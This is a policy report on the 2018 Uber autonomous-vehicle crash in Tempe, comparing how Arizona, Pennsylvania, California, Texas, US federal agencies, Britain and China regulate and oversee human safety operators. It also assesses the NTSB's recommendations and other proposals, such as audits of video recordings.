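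In 2018, Uber suppressed emergency braking for one second and relied on the operator. After the crash, it gradually shortened the delay, checking the effect each time, and then removed it. It also let the ADS increase its braking faster, which cut the time needed to reach maximum deceleration from 1.4 seconds to about 0.35.

The Tempe car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the ADS recognised the emergency, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, if it had started braking at once, it would have hit her at about 35 mph under the old build-up limit and about 24 mph under the new one. This assumes that the brakes respond instantly and that she is still in the car's path. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive an impact at 24 mph than at 35 mph.

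Volvo's City Safety could have done better because it doesn't depend on an attentive operator or on Uber's software classifying a pedestrian correctly. In most of Volvo's simulations of the crash, the car avoided Herzberg without having to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

Spare hardware alone doesn't provide this independence. Waymo's cars have duplicate computers and brakes that can stop them safely if the main system fails, and Zoox's robotaxi has an independent emergency brake, according to BGR. But when the main brakes work and the software doesn't identify a need to brake, spare brakes help only if another system in the car can also trigger them.

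Even within its speed range, City Safety can reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian. That is enough in principle to stop a car travelling at 25 mph, Uber's later test limit. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking at that speed after it removed the delay. However, a one-mile loop at 25 mph is an undemanding test, and Uber would have had to check again before using the same settings at 45 mph.

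## What do governments require of test operators and their employers?

Governments mostly regulate who may sit in the driver's seat of a test car and what paperwork the employer files. They do much less to check whether the operator watches the road. California has the most detailed American rules, which it rewrote in 2026, but even there the company trains its own operators and certifies them as competent. China's national rules go further in one respect, by requiring a video recording of the operator.

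### Arizona before and after the crash

Arizona had very few rules for safety operators when Elaine Herzberg died in March 2018. An executive order that Governor Doug Ducey signed in 2015 required state agencies to take any steps necessary to support the testing of self-driving vehicles. According to the NTSB's operations file, the developer had to authorise whoever operated the vehicle, and the owner had to submit proof of financial responsibility, which usually means insurance. The operator needed a US driving licence and the ability to direct the vehicle if required, though not necessarily from inside it. Strictly, the order imposed even these conditions only on pilot programmes at university campuses.

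The order required no training, and a company testing with someone aboard needed no permit, which was part of Arizona's appeal. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had no testing permit. Uber had argued that it didn't need one because a person was monitoring each car. It then trucked the cars to Arizona, where Ducey welcomed them.

Ducey signed another order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. It dealt mainly with cars that had nobody in them and added few requirements for cars with an operator. He suspended Uber's testing on 26 March, which showed that a state can act forcefully against a company without detailed rules. But Arizona had no routine way to learn before the crash that Uber's operators had started working alone, or that managers rarely watched the recordings.

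In 2021 the legislature wrote this arrangement into law. A company can still test with a licensed person in the car who can take over, and neither the company nor the operator needs a special permit. A company that runs vehicles with nobody aboard must give the state a written certification and a plan for dealing with the police. Arizona's lighter paperwork for cars with an operator makes sense if the operator is a reliable safeguard, but the Tempe crash put that in doubt.

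An operator who looks away in Arizona risks an ordinary traffic fine or, if someone gets hurt, a prosecution like Rafaela Vasquez's. The state has banned drivers from holding a phone since 2019, and police have been able to fine them for it since January 2021.

### Pennsylvania and the second person

Uber resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh in December 2018, under guidance that Pennsylvania's transport department (PennDOT) had issued that July. The guidance was not binding, because no statute let the department require a permit.

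A company that followed the guidance filed a notice naming its vehicles, its safety drivers and the counties where it would test. It also confirmed that a safety driver would be in the driver's seat and able to take immediate control, that every safety driver had completed the company's own training programme, and that the car would record data before a collision. The company promised to monitor its own compliance with these commitments.

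It then submitted a safety plan that described its training. According to the NTSB, the description had to cover fatigue, inattention and carelessness, including techniques for avoiding distraction. It also had to cover night driving, hazard perception and how operators decide when to switch off the ADS. Operators needed a criminal background check. These requirements addressed what had gone wrong in Tempe much more closely than anything in Arizona's order did.

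However, a company could easily avoid submitting the safety plan by submitting the voluntary "safety self-assessment" that the federal government had been inviting developers to write. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* describes many of these assessments as lacking meaningful safety or technical information. A company could follow Pennsylvania's guidance without describing its operator training, as long as it confirmed that its operators had received some.

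Under the guidance, the company had to put a "secondary safety associate" in the front passenger seat on roads with a speed limit above 25 mph. If it wanted to have only one person in the vehicle on those roads, it had to submit an enhanced training plan for the department to review.

Mill Avenue in Tempe had a 45 mph limit, so under Pennsylvania's guidance Uber would have had to justify removing the co-pilot to somebody outside the company, which it never had to do in Arizona. It is harder to tell whether Uber would have had to keep the co-pilot, because the guidance, as the NTSB summarises it, did not define "enhanced" training, and a three-week course with track time and staged faults might well have qualified.

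The speed threshold also makes more sense as a way to limit physical harm than as a way to keep operators attentive. A slower car does less harm and gives the operator more time to respond, but the operator is at least as likely to get bored at 25 mph as at 45. Uber kept two people in the car even on its 25 mph loop in Pittsburgh.

Pennsylvania's Act 130, a 2022 statute, replaced the state's voluntary system in July 2023. Companies now need a certificate of compliance from PennDOT to test highly automated vehicles, and the department can restrict or withdraw it. In 2018 the department could do little more than complain about a company that ignored its guidance.

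### California's permits

California has regulated test drivers since September 2014, according to the rule's history in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a full revision on 28 April 2026. In its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the DMV called the new rules the most comprehensive in the nation.

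Under the revised regulations, which are set out in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the company needs a testing permit, valid for two years, and proof that it can pay $5 million in damages. Each operator needs a permit too, and a copy must stay in the car. The operator has to be an employee, contractor or other person the company designates, with:

- a valid licence for the previous three years
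- no more than one violation point on their record
- no at-fault crash in which anyone was hurt or killed
- no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the previous ten years

Vasquez's two speeding violations would probably have made her ineligible in California, which normally gives one point for each speeding conviction. California's rule is stricter than Uber's own, though a speeding record is a weak predictor of whether someone will keep watching a car that drives itself.

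The company must also enrol its operators in a DMV programme that notifies employers when something new appears on a worker's driving record. It must immediately remove any operator who stops qualifying, and verify that they qualify again before reinstating them.

The DMV has enforced this kind of duty. In May 2022 it revoked the permit that let Pony.ai, a Chinese-American developer, test with safety operators, because the company had failed to monitor their driving records. This is the clearest known case of an American regulator punishing a company over its operators. The DMV could find the problem because the evidence was in its own database, but it has no such data on where operators look during a shift.

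#### Training that the company certifies

California requires companies to teach operators what the ADS can and can't do, including lessons behind the wheel with an experienced driver. They must also teach defensive driving, with practice in recovering from dangerous situations, and match the training to the operator's experience and the system's maturity. Adjusting for maturity is sensible because a prototype that fails every few miles needs different supervision from one that fails every few weeks.

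The company sends the DMV an outline of the course and reports any material change within ten business days. It also certifies that each operator has finished the course and gives the completion date. But the training rule does not require an exam, a pass mark or a set number of hours, and it includes nothing about fatigue or distraction, so Uber's 2017 course would probably have satisfied it.

The rules on fatigue and readiness are stricter for people who drive test vehicles remotely than for operators in the vehicle. The company must describe how it assesses the risk of fatigue in its remote drivers and how it will reduce the effects. It must also assess whether each remote driver is ready for their specific tasks. There is no obvious reason to require this for remote drivers but not for in-vehicle operators, who may work night shifts. Among in-vehicle operators, only those testing heavy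 vehicles have to follow the working-hours rules for commercial drivers.

The duty to pay attention is also loosely worded. An operator must have "situational awareness" of the system and the road, *or* be "actively monitoring the vehicle's operations" and capable of taking immediate control. An operator who satisfies either half complies with the literal wording. Under the regulation's firmer definition of a test driver, the person is expected to monitor the road and supervise the ADS, and the DMV would presumably read the two provisions together.

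A new requirement could lead to reviews of operators' vigilance. Companies applying for a permit must now describe their safety case, even for tests with an operator aboard, and the DMV may consult outside experts about it. The safety case must cover the company's safety management system and follow relevant standards, which might include SAE's guidance for test operators. However, no heading in the DMV's list of core elements is about in-vehicle operators, so a reviewer would have to raise the subject unprompted.

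Judging by its fees, the state doesn't seem to plan to examine operators itself. An application costs $3,600 for up to ten vehicles and 20 operators, plus $50 for each additional set of up to that size. A company the size of Uber's Tempe operation, with 40 cars and 254 operators, would pay about $4,200, or less than $17 per operator, which might cover a check of each person's driving record.

#### What the state hears about

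From about late August 2026, companies testing with operators must report monthly on takeovers that followed a failure of the ADS, giving the time, location and cause of each. The possible causes include software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users, but not an operator taking over late because they were looking at a phone.

Like the companies' own takeover logs, these reports leave out any error that the operator missed and that did no harm. A fleet with inattentive operators could therefore have fewer reported takeovers than a fleet with attentive ones.

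Crash reports are more informative. The company has to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in autonomous mode and keep it for three years. The DMV can ask for video and other supplementary information. But the stored data must come from the autonomous technology's sensors, which point mostly at the road. None of the rules on test drivers, training, crash reports or takeover reports requires an inward-facing camera. In Tempe, even 30 seconds of interior video would have missed most of Vasquez's downward glances.

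#### Penalties for the company and the operator

The DMV can refuse, suspend or revoke a company's permit for breaking the rules, or for an act or omission by an employee or contractor that makes testing unreasonably risky. A company could therefore lose its permit because an operator used a phone. The department normally gives 15 days' notice, but must act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can demand a hearing. To get the permit back, it has to explain how it has fixed the problem.

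Since the 2026 revision, the department can also impose smaller penalties. It can limit how many cars a company runs, when and where it runs them, or require it to put operators back in cars that were running without them. This should make enforcement more likely, because a regulator may hesitate to shut a company down over one distracted operator but be willing to take ten of its cars off the road.

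A regulator that requires an operator as a penalty assumes that a car is safer with one. The DMV took the same view in October 2023, after a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits but let the company keep its permit to test with safety operators.

The main sanction for operators is losing the right to do the job. They must also obey California's traffic laws while the ADS is driving, so police could presumably ticket an operator for holding a phone.

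#### Which cars need a permit

These requirements apply only to systems at SAE levels 3 to 5. A company does not need a testing permit for a level 2 system, even if the employee supervising it does the same work as one supervising a higher-level system. This gives companies a reason to describe a prototype as driver assistance.

The 2026 rules cover vehicles designed "with the goal" of reaching level 3 or above, and the DMV can use demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage to decide whether a vehicle qualifies. A car can count as an autonomous test vehicle whether or not a person is monitoring it, so Uber's 2016 argument would fail under the wording of these rules.

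The state also requires most companies to drive 50,000 test miles with an operator before they can apply to test without one. That is roughly a year's city driving for one full-time operator. Companies testing heavy trucks must drive 500,000 miles, up to 400,000 of which can be outside California. The state banned tests of these trucks until April, and their makers must now begin testing with a safety driver, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

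### Texas makes the software the driver

Texas, by contrast, let companies run automated vehicles for years without a state permit, and its new law is mainly about the vehicle. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the automated driving system is legally the vehicle's operator whenever the system is engaged, including when police or courts assess whether the vehicle obeyed traffic law. A citation goes to the vehicle's owner or, if the vehicle runs under a state authorisation, to the company that holds the authorisation.

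The Texas law took effect in September 2025, but companies had until 28 May 2026 to comply. Since that date, every company operating automated vehicles commercially has needed an active authorisation, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The word "commercially" may exclude test cars that carry no passengers or freight, and with them much of safety operators' ordinary work.

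To get an authorisation, a company must certify that its vehicles comply with traffic law, have a recording device, use an ADS that meets federal law, and can stop safely if the system fails, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026). These requirements cover only the vehicles and leave training for the person in the driver's seat to the employer.

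So if a test car runs a red light in Texas, the company should get the ticket. This is fairer to an operator who was watching the road but had no time to react. It may not protect an operator who was distracted by a show, because a Texas prosecutor could plausibly bring a charge similar to endangerment, to which Vasquez pleaded guilty. That charge concerns a person's own recklessness, so the prosecutor would not have to claim that the operator was legally driving.

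In June 2026, when Texas began enforcing its requirements for commercial automated vehicles, it also opened an online process for complaints about serious safety problems with them, according to the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Members of the public might notice a car driving badly, but they would rarely be able to see that its operator had been looking at a phone for ten minutes.

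### What federal law adds

The US government regulates vehicles and leaves most questions about drivers to the states. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles. It can also investigate defects and order recalls, including for prototype automated driving systems. No federal rule requires a company to manage the risks of testing on public roads, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and none sets training or attention standards for the operators of ordinary test cars.

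Trucks are an exception, because federal rules limit commercial drivers' working hours and require drug tests for those who need a commercial licence. The limits on hours begin at a gross vehicle weight rating of 10,001 pounds, well above the 6,635 pounds of Uber's Volvo.

Federal law does require crash reports for test cars. NHTSA first ordered companies to submit them in 2021, and the current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to named manufacturers and operating companies, and covers prototypes whether or not a safety operator is aboard.

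| | Crash involving an ADS | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag opens, or a vehicle needs towing | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Less serious | Damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month |

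A crash counts if the ADS was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This matters for supervised cars because an operator who grabs the wheel at the last moment, as Vasquez did, switches the ADS off. Without the 30-second window, a company might argue that a person had been driving.

The order would probably also have covered the crash in which a Waymo operator, while asleep, accidentally switched off the ADS. If the minivan hit the median within 30 seconds of that, Waymo would now have to report the crash the following month, since no other vehicle was involved.

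The order covers only crashes. When NHTSA sought renewed approval to collect the reports, in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it rejected requests to add near misses because they would increase the burden on companies. It expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year from 67 companies and estimates that each takes two hours to prepare. Near misses would be harder to define than crashes, but reports of them would be far more useful for overseeing safety operators, because most lapses of attention never lead to a collision.

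The reports are weak evidence about operators in two other ways. Companies don't have to state how far their fleets drove, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of the written narrative confidential, and the narrative is where they would most naturally explain that an operator was looking down. If a company learns about an operator's phone use only after reporting a serious crash, it may have to update the report, because new information for the narrative is one of the grounds for requiring an update.

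A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report fully on the crash in San Francisco. The order places no duty on the test operator, who can't be fined under it.

California has written the June 2025 version of the federal requirements into its own rules, so they would still apply there if the federal government withdrew the order. NHTSA instead plans to make the order a permanent regulation. It also wants to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws with consistent federal requirements. If it ever replaced state laws on testing with a person aboard, the United States could lose its only rules that deal directly with operators, unless the federal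 government wrote its own.

### Britain's code and its new Act

Britain does not require a permit for a trial with a safety operator. The government publishes a code of practice, which companies don't have to follow, although a court may consider a failure to follow it. The operator must hold the right class of licence and be ready, able and willing to take control. Ordinary traffic law applies throughout, so an operator who used a phone could be prosecuted just as a bus driver could. This is why the trainer on the Oxfordshire minibus could tell his operators that they were as responsible as any bus driver.

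The code makes companies responsible for training, and no official examiner tests the operators. Automotive Testing Technology International reported in March 2019 that, under point 4.14, companies should have sound procedures to ensure their operators are competent. Companies are also expected to write a safety case before they start testing.

In 2019 CAT Driver Training, a British company, offered a way to meet this expectation when it won accreditation for a four-day course for safety drivers. The course included written tests and practice on public roads and on five circuits at the Millbrook proving ground. An awarding body accredited it, so the government still had no part in checking what drivers learned. The course was more than twice as long as the Oxfordshire one and much shorter than Uber's.

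The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does little to change this. As in Arizona, lawmakers gave more attention to cars that no longer have an operator. The Act creates a system for authorising vehicles that can safely drive themselves, and it protects the person in the driver's seat of an authorised vehicle from prosecution for how it drives. That protection doesn't cover a safety operator supervising an unauthorised prototype. The government planned to bring the main system into force in the second half of 2027, and to allow small passenger services without a safety operator before then.

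### China's recorded operators

Three Chinese ministries issued national rules for road tests in 2021, building on a 2018 version. A test operator must have an employment or service contract with the company, at least three years' driving experience and a clean record on drink-driving, drugs and serious crashes. The company trains the operator and confirms that they know the test procedures and can handle an emergency. During the test, the operator must stay in the driver's seat and watch the vehicle and its surroundings.

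Before a trial, companies must apply for approval from a city or provincial authority, which reviews the vehicle's test results and the operator's qualifications. California also requires approval before testing, but Britain does not.

The vehicle must also record what the operator does. It has to store data starting at least 90 seconds before a crash or system failure, including video and audio from inside the vehicle that show the operator and how they interact with the controls. An investigator should be able to see where the operator was looking. But the rules don't require anyone to watch the uneventful footage, and a recording that authorities examine only after a crash has the same weakness as Uber's camera in Tempe.

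If the test car breaks a traffic law, the police deal with the operator under the same laws as other drivers. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations also hold the driver responsible, and shift responsibility to the vehicle's owner or manager only when a fully self-driving car has no driver. In Texas, by contrast, the company gets the ticket even with a person in the seat. The company can lose its approval to test after a serious crash or violation.

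Cities add their own testing stages. Beijing has let companies move the operator from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back seat and finally to a remote office as their systems improve. Each move leaves the operator less able to correct an error they notice. From the passenger seat, for example, they can't steer in the usual way.

### What an authority can see

Regulators can check licences, insurance certificates and course outlines without leaving the office. To check whether operators pay attention, they would need footage from ordinary shifts or an inspector in the car, and none of these governments is known to routinely collect such footage or send inspectors. The known penalties are for missing permits, poor records, incomplete reports and crashes, all of which regulators can identify without watching operators at work.

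| Place | Duties on paper | What an authority checks | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Licensed operator able to take over; insurance | Little before a crash when someone is aboard | Suspended Uber's testing in March 2018, after the crash |
| Pennsylvania | 2018: company training, and a second person above 25 mph or an enhanced training plan. Since 2023: a state certificate | Company's application | No well-known case over an operator |
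| California | Operator permit, clean record, company training, monitoring of the road and the ADS | Driving records, course outline, safety case description, crash and takeover reports | Revoked Uber's registrations in 2016 and Pony.ai's permit in 2022; suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 |
| Texas | Authorisation for commercial vehicles; nothing specific on operator training | Company's certifications, public complaints | Enforcement began in mid-2026; no well-known case over an operator |
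| US federal government | Crash reports from named companies; working hours and drug tests for many truck operators | Crash reports, with follow-up investigations | Cruise paid $1.5 million in 2024 over an incomplete report |
| Britain | Licensed and attentive operator under traffic law; training and a safety case under a non-binding code | No permit review; police can enforce traffic law | No well-known case over a trial operator |
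| China | Experienced operator with a clean record, company training, constant monitoring, interior recording | Operator's qualifications and vehicle tests before approval; recordings after a crash | No well-known case over an operator's attention |

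## What oversight has been proposed, and what would it change?

Most proposals since the Tempe crash would make a company explain how it keeps its safety operators attentive, and have somebody outside the company judge the explanation. They differ in who must act, what evidence the company has to show and who evaluates it. Many would not expose a distracted operator before a crash, because a plan only describes what managers intend to do. In 2018, for example, Uber's managers were already supposed to be making random checks of operators' recordings.

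### The NTSB's six recommendations

The NTSB can't make rules, so it sends recommendations to organisations that can. In December 2019 it sent recommendations to NHTSA, the state of Arizona, Uber and the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state licensing agencies (NTSB, 2019). The recommendation statuses below come from the NTSB's summary of its automated-vehicle investigations, as it stood in August 2026.

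| Number | Who must act | What the company must show | Who evaluates it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | A safety self-assessment, compulsory for anyone testing on public roads | Nobody, under this recommendation alone | No closing date |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Safeguards in that report, including adequate monitoring of operators' engagement | NHTSA, on a continuing basis | No closing date |
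| H-19-49 | Arizona | An application with a plan for managing crashes and operator inattentiveness | The experts in H-19-50 | No closing date |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | The same application | A task group of experts, before the state grants a permit | No closing date |
| H-19-51 | AAMVA, by encouraging all states to adopt both Arizona measures | The same kind of application | Each state's own experts | Closed 15 December 2020 |
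| H-19-52 | Uber | A completed safety management system | Uber itself | Closed 26 April 2024 |

The NTSB closes some recommendations after an unacceptable response, so a closing date doesn't prove that the recipient complied. AAMVA only had to inform and encourage the states, so it could comply even if no state acted. By the time the NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber, another developer had bought Uber's self-driving division.

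Arizona moved in the opposite direction with a 2021 law that lets a company test with an operator aboard without a special permit, so there is no application for experts to read. Sumwalt told the Senate that 21 states had no rules on testing in November 2019. Arizona was among the 29 that had some, so having a policy did not reliably show that anyone reviewed the tests.

Recommendation H-19-48 addresses the problem in Tempe fairly directly, because NHTSA would have to decide whether each company monitors its operators adequately, and keep reviewing that decision. These reviews would reveal a distracted operator only if NHTSA asked for the right evidence. A month's log of which recordings managers watched and what they saw would be much more useful than a description of the cameras, which would not reveal distraction at all.

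A safety management system is oversight that a company runs itself. Managers list the hazards, assign a control to each one, then check that the controls work. If video review is one of the controls, someone has to check that it is happening. The NTSB says a complete system would have addressed every issue that made Uber's testing unsafe.

Uber had adopted an aviation-style system by 2020, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. Christopher SanGiovanni, Uber's director of organizational safety, said the system covered the whole "self-driving enterprise", including how effective the operators were. Its weakness is that the company evaluates itself, and Uber's managers had been poor judges of their own oversight.

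### Why NHTSA declined

In its reply of 6 March 2020, NHTSA (2020) shared the NTSB's concern about testing but refused to make the reports compulsory. It knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information for safety. Without agreed measures, a regulator can collect documents but has trouble telling which describe a safe test. NHTSA thought voluntary disclosure was the quickest way forward for now. It promised to reconsider the recommendations when there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable.

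This is a serious argument about the software. Sumwalt had already acknowledged that a standard "vision test" for a self-driving car would be difficult to design. But he concluded instead that an evaluator without performance measures should examine the company's safeguards as a whole.

NHTSA's argument is much weaker when applied to safety operators. Even without an industry consensus, an official can ask how many shifts a manager reviewed last month, how many operators were looking away and what the company did about them. NHTSA's guidance covered 12 subjects, from cybersecurity to crashworthiness, but was vague about operators' attention. In it, NHTSA encouraged companies to "consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate to incorporate driver engagement monitoring".

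Only 23 of the 66 companies with California test permits had submitted a voluntary disclosure report by 2020, according to FreightWaves. Ensar Becic, a project manager at the NTSB, said some were detailed and technical, while others were "marketing brochures".

NHTSA is still working on the measures it lacked in 2020. The Office of Management and Budget's register of planned rules includes a request for public comment on how to assess the safety of vehicles with an ADS. In July 2026 NHTSA also announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an SAE affiliate to gather data for the first performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). If the consortium finishes on time, more than nine years will have passed since NHTSA's letter. The standards will presumably measure how well the car drives, so waiting for them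 does little to improve oversight of operators.

### AV STEP, the voluntary programme

NHTSA came closer to the NTSB's idea in January 2025, when it proposed a national programme called AV STEP. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) set out two ways to join. Step 1 was for cars that relied on "fallback personnel", NHTSA's term for safety operators, and Step 2 was for cars that didn't. Level 2 systems were not eligible, and companies with legally compliant cars did not have to take part.

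An applicant would have needed an assessment by an independent assessor, who would have decided which industry standards were relevant. The assessor would then have judged whether the applicant met each one fully, partly or not at all, and whether it had good reasons for any gaps. SAE's guidance for test operators, J3018, would have been an obvious standard to consider at Step 1.

The assessor would also examine the company's safety case, including the safety indicators it relied on, whether its arrangements for a human to step in were effective, and whether it had accounted for human factors among its operators. NHTSA would then make its own decision and set conditions, such as where the company could test and how many cars it could use. Participants would report to NHTSA regularly and after certain events, and NHTSA would publish much of what it received.

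At Step 1, the assessor could accept a safety claim that relied on an operator to cover for the software, even if the evidence for the software alone fell short. Uber, for instance, might have argued that its ADS did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, but that the operator would brake for them. That argument would depend on whether the operator was watching, and a competent assessor would want proof. NHTSA cited a safety report by the developer Aurora as an example of this approach. Aurora's safety case for supervised vehicles included claims about how it hired and trained operators and what procedures they followed.

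However, the assessor would have judged whether the proof was sufficient. A random sample of recordings might have revealed an operator watching a show, but an assessor who accepted a course outline as evidence of attention would have missed her.

NHTSA proposed to bar participants in its programme from carrying members of the public in cars that relied on a safety operator, partly because it was unsure whether operators would stay attentive. But a company that wanted to carry passengers this way could have stayed out of the programme.

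NHTSA withdrew the proposal in late June 2026, citing its re-evaluation, the comments it received and its progress on other initiatives. It had wanted to oversee a substantial share of self-driving operations, but the comments suggested few companies would join, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The ACES Mobility Coalition objected to the reporting and to new restrictions on operations. Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessors and how the programme should fit with state rules.

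The National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted NHTSA to make the programme mandatory because companies should not run unproven technology on unpredictable public roads. Low enrolment is a good reason to drop a voluntary programme, but not to reject a mandatory one. A voluntary programme also tends to attract companies that already have good records, while those that never look at their recordings can stay out.

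### What Congress is considering

Members of Congress have introduced bills on automated vehicles in every recent session. The Congressional Research Service (2026) traces them from the 114th Congress, which began in 2015, to the current 119th. Congress has given direction only through transport funding acts, in the form of grants and studies.

Several bills pending in mid-2026 could create a federal framework and change how NHTSA exempts vehicles from its safety standards, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Congress may consider them with the next large transport funding act. Exemptions matter most for vehicles built without a steering wheel or pedals. A test car like Uber's Volvo, with ordinary controls and a safety operator, generally needs no exemption, so a bill that dealt only with exemptions would not change most supervised testing.

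In a letter to Congress on 22 July 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). These requirements would extend to other companies what the NTSB had asked of Uber. The passage Mondaq quotes does not specify whether they would apply when a safety operator is aboard, or who would inspect the results. Both points would determine whether the requirements helped expose distracted operators.

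Duffy also wanted a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws. If it overrode California's checks on operators' driving records without replacing them, participants' operators would face less scrutiny than they do now. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, argued in a March letter for "rigorous oversight, not assumptions or unverified assurances from industry", as Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reported.

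### Standards, licences, audits and protected workers

Other ideas apply more directly to operators or their managers. Most began as voluntary practices or as parts of broader schemes, and making them law for test operators would go further than their originators did.

| Idea | Where it comes from | What the company must show | Who evaluates it | Would it expose a distracted operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
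| Make J3018 binding | *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024) recommends it as the minimum for public testing | Procedures for training, workload, monitoring and debriefs | A regulator or its assessor | Only if they ask for monitoring results |
| License operators by examination | SAE's voluntary skills certification of July 2026 | A certificate for each operator | SAE-certified examiners | No |
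| Audit training and video review | An extension of the independent assessment in NHTSA's AV STEP | Training records and recordings of ordinary shifts | An outside auditor | Yes, if the auditor chooses the shifts |
| Publish measures of operators' performance | Koopman and Osyk's safety case depends on such measures, and AV STEP would have published company reports | How often operators look away or miss errors | Regulators, researchers and the public | It would expose an inattentive fleet, but not a particular person |
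| Protect workers who report hazards | James Reason's "just culture", and Uber's reporting policy after the crash | A reporting channel and no retaliation | The company, or an agency that hears complaints | Yes, if a colleague sees the distraction |

A law that made J3018 binding would make operator monitoring mandatory instead of advisory. J3018 doesn't cover performance data, so a law that simply copied it could require monitoring without requiring the records that prove it took place. Legislators would need to add a record-keeping requirement.

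A licensing body could also withdraw a licence, so that an operator fired by one company for watching shows could not quietly start at another. California's permit rules already bar operators with bad driving records, but they don't cover distraction that never led to a ticket or a crash.

An audit of recordings would be cheap. With the sample suggested earlier, 30 random frames per shift at five seconds each, an auditor could check a shift for each of Uber's 254 operators in Tempe in about ten and a half hours:

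254 × 30 × 5 seconds = 38,100 seconds ≈ 10.6 hours

The auditor would also need time to retrieve the recordings and follow up suspicious cases. The company must not choose which shifts the auditor reviews, because it could pick its best ones.

Published figures could mislead, because a company that reviews many recordings will find more lapses than one that reviews few. Each company would therefore need to publish both how often operators looked away and how many randomly chosen shifts it reviewed. A common definition of looking away would also matter, since checking the mirrors is part of the job.

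Section 30171 of title 49 of the US Code already bars vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships from punishing employees who report safety defects. But a distracted colleague may not count as a vehicle defect, and an operator hired through a contractor may not work for an employer the law covers. A rule for test programmes could extend the protection to reports of operator inattention and to contractors' employees. It would help less when operators work alone, because no colleague is there to notice and report inattention.

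### The case against more oversight

One argument against extra oversight is that it could delay improvements that would prevent crashes. Writing reports for a regulator takes engineers away from fixing software, and a small developer has fewer people to spare than Alphabet does. According to Sumwalt's testimony, 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018. If mature self-driving cars could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each month of delay would mean about 300 more deaths.

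The calculation is a better argument for quick, narrow oversight than for no oversight. It assumes that oversight delays the technology as a whole, but a review of one test programme might delay one company by a few weeks, and an audit of recordings need not stop any cars. The Tempe crash kept Uber's self-driving cars off public roads for nine months. Sumwalt also expected great benefits from automation, but he thought unfinished systems needed safeguards until they had proved safer than human drivers.

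The industry had a better case against AV STEP in particular. Its application form began with 14 items, including the make and location of each sensor and the features for disabled passengers, and also required maps, speeds, a data plan and much else. Only a small part of this concerned operators, so a company could reasonably object to the whole proposal while accepting a check on its video reviews.

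Critics expect mandatory safety reports to produce paperwork without improving safety, and they can cite the NTSB's own evidence that companies submitted marketing brochures when reports were voluntary. Companies may do the same under a legal requirement. Uber's documents would probably have looked good, since it had a phone ban, cameras and a three-week course. The best way to address this problem is to require evidence of what managers have done, such as a dated log of checks, and to let an outsider compare it with the recordings. A company could still falsify the log, but that is riskier than describing a policy it doesn't follow.

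Trade secrets are a concern when reports reveal how well an ADS works. A competitor could learn a lot from the location and cause of every takeover, and a hostile reader could take a cautious company's many takeovers as a sign of poor software. NHTSA's plan to publish much of each application would have made companies more worried. But the share of time operators look away reveals very little about the software, so a regulator could receive detailed records in confidence and publish only the figures on attention.

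Companies that test in several states also face different forms, deadlines and definitions, which costs money without making safety operators more attentive. A single federal rule would fix that, and some industry commenters on AV STEP wanted one. Others preferred to leave oversight to the states, according to Crowell & Moring. NHTSA had proposed to leave state laws in force, so AV STEP would have added federal oversight on top of the state rules.

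NHTSA usually regulates vehicles and states regulate drivers, but this division works poorly for test cars. Sumwalt pointed out that it may be unclear whether the person or the computer is in control. Each level of government can then leave regulation of the operator to the other. A shared minimum standard for operators would address the complaint about differing state rules if states accepted it in place of their own, but states with stricter rules would have to give up their extra requirements.

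### Who would have noticed in Tempe?

The proposals vary widely in whether they would have forced anyone to discover, before 18 March 2018, that Uber's managers rarely watched the recordings.

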